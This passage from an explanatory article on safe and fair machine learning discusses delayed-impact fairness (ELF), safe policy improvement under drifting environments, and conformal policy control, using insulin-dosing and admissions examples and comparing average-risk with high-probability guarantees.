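where I is the delayed effect, such as a person's savings rate two years after the decision, and τ is the level that the group's average has to reach. If the bank sets τ to the average under its present model, the constraint means that the group must not end up worse off than it is now.

Earlier methods needed a formula for how decisions affect savings. ELF needs records instead, including each applicant's later savings rate and the probability with which the old model made its prediction. It reweights these records by importance sampling, as the insulin algorithm did.

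Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people who had been in foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted whether a person would have a full-time job after leaving care. Its delayed effects had to be at least as good as the old classifier's for both Black and White youths, with δ at 10% for each group. In 500 trials for each amount of data, ELF never returned a classifier that violated either requirement. The comparison methods, which included the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with ordinary fairness definitions, never met both requirements.

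With fewer than 1,000 records, ELF returned no classifier. At 1,000 records its classifiers were 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the others, and the difference shrank with more data. With 4,096 records it returned a classifier in 91% of the trials.

However, the delayed effects in this experiment were artificial. In the main version, a formula set each person's outcome to 0.9 times the classifier's own prediction plus some noise, so predicting that someone would have a job automatically improved their simulated outcome. A new classifier could therefore satisfy the constraint by predicting jobs at least as often as the old one in each group. The trials support the statistical method but provide no evidence about what happens to young people after foster care.

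Weber and colleagues warn that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the data were collected. This condition is hard to meet for delayed effects, because if the bank wants to limit an effect that takes ten years to appear, its newest usable records are ten years old.

### Environments that drift

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), by Chandak and colleagues, argues that slow changes, which may seem safe to ignore, can be more deceptive than fast ones and make existing algorithms more likely to deploy an unsafe policy.

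Suppose a patient's body changes so that the rate of bad days under one insulin policy climbs evenly from 2% to 6% over a year. The year's average is 4%, so with enough data the policy passes a safety test with a limit of 5%. But the rate is already above the limit by the time of the test, and if the trend continues, it will average 8% over the following year.

Chandak and colleagues use forecasting to anticipate such changes. In this example, a forecast would extend the rising trend, and the algorithm could reject the policy based on the predicted rate. The doctor does not have to specify anything more, but the guarantee now depends on performance following a smooth trend. An infection that changes the patient's insulin needs overnight would violate this assumption.

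Anyone who tampers with the data can void these guarantees too, because the proofs assume genuine records.

### Holding a new policy close to a trusted one

A new policy changes conditions simply by acting differently from the old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that software can calculate this change. It can compute how often each policy would choose an action, even though nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to that action.

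Their method, conformal policy control (CPC), starts with a trusted policy π₀ and a new policy π₁ that someone has trained to perform better. The user declares a risk level α, which is the largest acceptable average harm, and the trusted policy must already meet it. CPC then gives each action a probability proportional to

min(π₁(a), β · π₀(a)),

where β is a cap on how far the new policy may depart from the old one. If the new policy would choose an action more than β times as often as the old one, CPC cuts it back to β times. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

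Suppose insulin software picks a cautious, medium or strong setting each day, and these settings lead to a bad day 1%, 2% and 10% of the time.

| Cap β | Cautious | Medium | Strong | Bad days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 or less (trusted policy) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 43% | 5.3% |
| 6 or more (new policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.7% |

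If the user sets α to 5%, a cap of 2 is acceptable and a cap of 3 is not. To apply a cap of 2, the software draws a setting from the new policy. It always accepts a cautious or medium setting, but accepts a strong one only a third of the time and otherwise draws again. Nobody has to retrain the new policy, and the user can change α later.

The rates in the last column are unknown, so CPC estimates them from records of earlier actions, which initially all come from the trusted policy. It reweights the records for each cap and adds one imaginary record with the worst possible harm, to allow for the next case. It starts with the tightest cap and loosens it until the estimate exceeds α, then uses the previous cap. It stops there even if a looser cap looks safe, because one of many caps may look safe by luck.

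If all the weights are equal, this is the rule Wang and colleagues used for translated sentences, (E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, except that E is now the number of harmful records among the n records.

### An average promise and a probable one

For CPC, Prinster and colleagues prove that average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible harm. Here ε is not the tolerance of earlier sections but a measure of how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one record were different. The abstract says that CPC provably enforces the user's declared risk tolerance, which leaves out the second term. With α at 5%, B at 1 and ε at 0.02, the bound is 6.9%, and a user without technical training would have no idea what ε is. The theorem also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so in practice the software approximates them. By the standard that Thomas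 and colleagues set for their own algorithms, this is closer to a quasi-Seldonian guarantee.

Even without these complications, a limit on average risk differs from a Seldonian guarantee. For example, 100 hospitals might each use their own records to set up a system, with a 5% limit on harm.

- An average-risk guarantee would allow 90 hospitals to have a harm rate of 1% and the other 10 to have a rate of 41%, because the average is 5%.
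- A Seldonian guarantee with δ at 5% would allow about 5 hospitals to exceed the limit by any amount. If the other 95 were exactly at the limit and these 5 harmed every patient, the average would be 9.75%.

Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that neither guarantee is stronger in every respect. A company that runs thousands of similar systems may care mostly about the average, while a hospital with a single system would probably prefer to know that its own is likely to be within the limit.

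The average-risk guarantee needs less data. With equal weights, 19 records without harm are enough for a risk level of 5%, whereas 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 5% takes 59. Users who see "5%" in both cases may not realise that the guarantees differ. Neither guarantee applies to a particular patient, since both average over all the cases a system handles.

### Safety against exploration

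CPC makes it unusually easy to see how caution limits learning. With α at 2.2%, the software in the insulin example could only repeat the trusted policy, so it would rarely learn anything new about the strong setting. A higher α lets it try that setting more often, and the resulting records may later justify a looser cap, but the patient has more bad days in the meantime.

The experiments suggest that some restraint can also improve performance. In one, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols that stood in for biological molecules. Many possible sequences were infeasible, and without CPC the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With α above 0.6, the model ended up with slightly better sequences than without CPC, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

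In another experiment, software chose which records to learn from in three prediction problems, with α at 20%. CPC kept violations at that level while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of the uncontrolled version. In a search for the highest point of a mathematical surface, CPC kept violations well below an α of 40%. A standard method exceeded 40% at all three settings the researchers tried, and its results were no better than CPC's.

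Prinster and colleagues also tested a related method that removes doubtful claims from a chatbot's medical answers. Across 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims among those it kept was at or below each chosen level, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The method only filtered answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had already written, so this experiment did not test the cap on a policy.

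The risk levels in the policy experiments are very high for anything that could hurt a person. A scientist can accept that 60% of proposed molecules are impossible to make, but no doctor would accept bad outcomes on 60% of days. CPC may work equally well at a 1% risk level, but the experiments do not show how much exploration would then remain. The cap also prevents the new policy from taking any action that the trusted policy never takes, because β times zero is zero.

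### Regulating a model that someone else trained

Prinster and colleagues think the greatest difference between CPC and Seldonian algorithms is that CPC can make an unsafe model usable. They argue that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate an existing model from a third party. In the insulin example, a safety test would reject the new policy because it causes bad days 6.7% of the time, whereas CPC would keep much of the policy's behaviour and lower the rate to 4.5%. This is an advantage for a hospital that buys its software and cannot retrain it.

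The difference is smaller than it seems, because a Seldonian safety test can follow any kind of training. A designer could choose β using one part of the records and test the capped policy on the rest. This would combine CPC's flexibility with a high-probability guarantee, but it would require more data.

CPC also requires the probability that each policy assigns to each action. A hospital could get these numbers for a model it runs on its own computers, but the supplier of a commercial system may not reveal them.

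### Whether a user would notice

CPC allows for changes in the policy's behaviour but not for changes in the cases it receives. Prinster and colleagues say the system may need recalibration if patients start to ask different questions. Someone would have to notice that change before recalibrating the system.

A change in the mix of people is the easiest change to detect. A designer could state a condition beside the guarantee, such as "valid while at most 30% of capable women applicants are over 25". The university can't tell who is capable until grades arrive, but it can count older applicants immediately, and a sharp rise would be a good reason to test again.

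A change in the people within a group is harder to detect. In the earlier example, the university could still infer the women's new success rate without waiting for grades. The classifier would predict success for 62% of women, which implies a success rate of (62 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 70%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves that fairness gaps can be estimated in a similar way. But the calculation assumes that the classifier's error rates have stayed the same, and a user without statistical training could hardly judge whether they have.

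People are likely to miss a slow change even when they can recognise every bad day. Suppose a patient's rate of bad days doubles from 4% to 8%, and the patient becomes suspicious after three or more bad days in a month. The patient would still notice nothing unusual in 57% of months, because those months would have two or fewer bad days. The same threshold would have caused a false alarm in about 12% of months at the old rate.

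Software can watch for changes more reliably. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitors that use conformal martingales. These work like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds that new cases differ from old ones. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so reaching that amount is a good reason to raise an alarm. With a built-in monitor, noticing change would be the designer's job instead of the user's.

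After an alarm, the user would still have to decide what to do, and might not know whether the change affects the limit. Going back to the old system may not help, because whoever judged it safe also did so under the old conditions. The university's previous classifier, for example, may overlook older women just as often as the new one.
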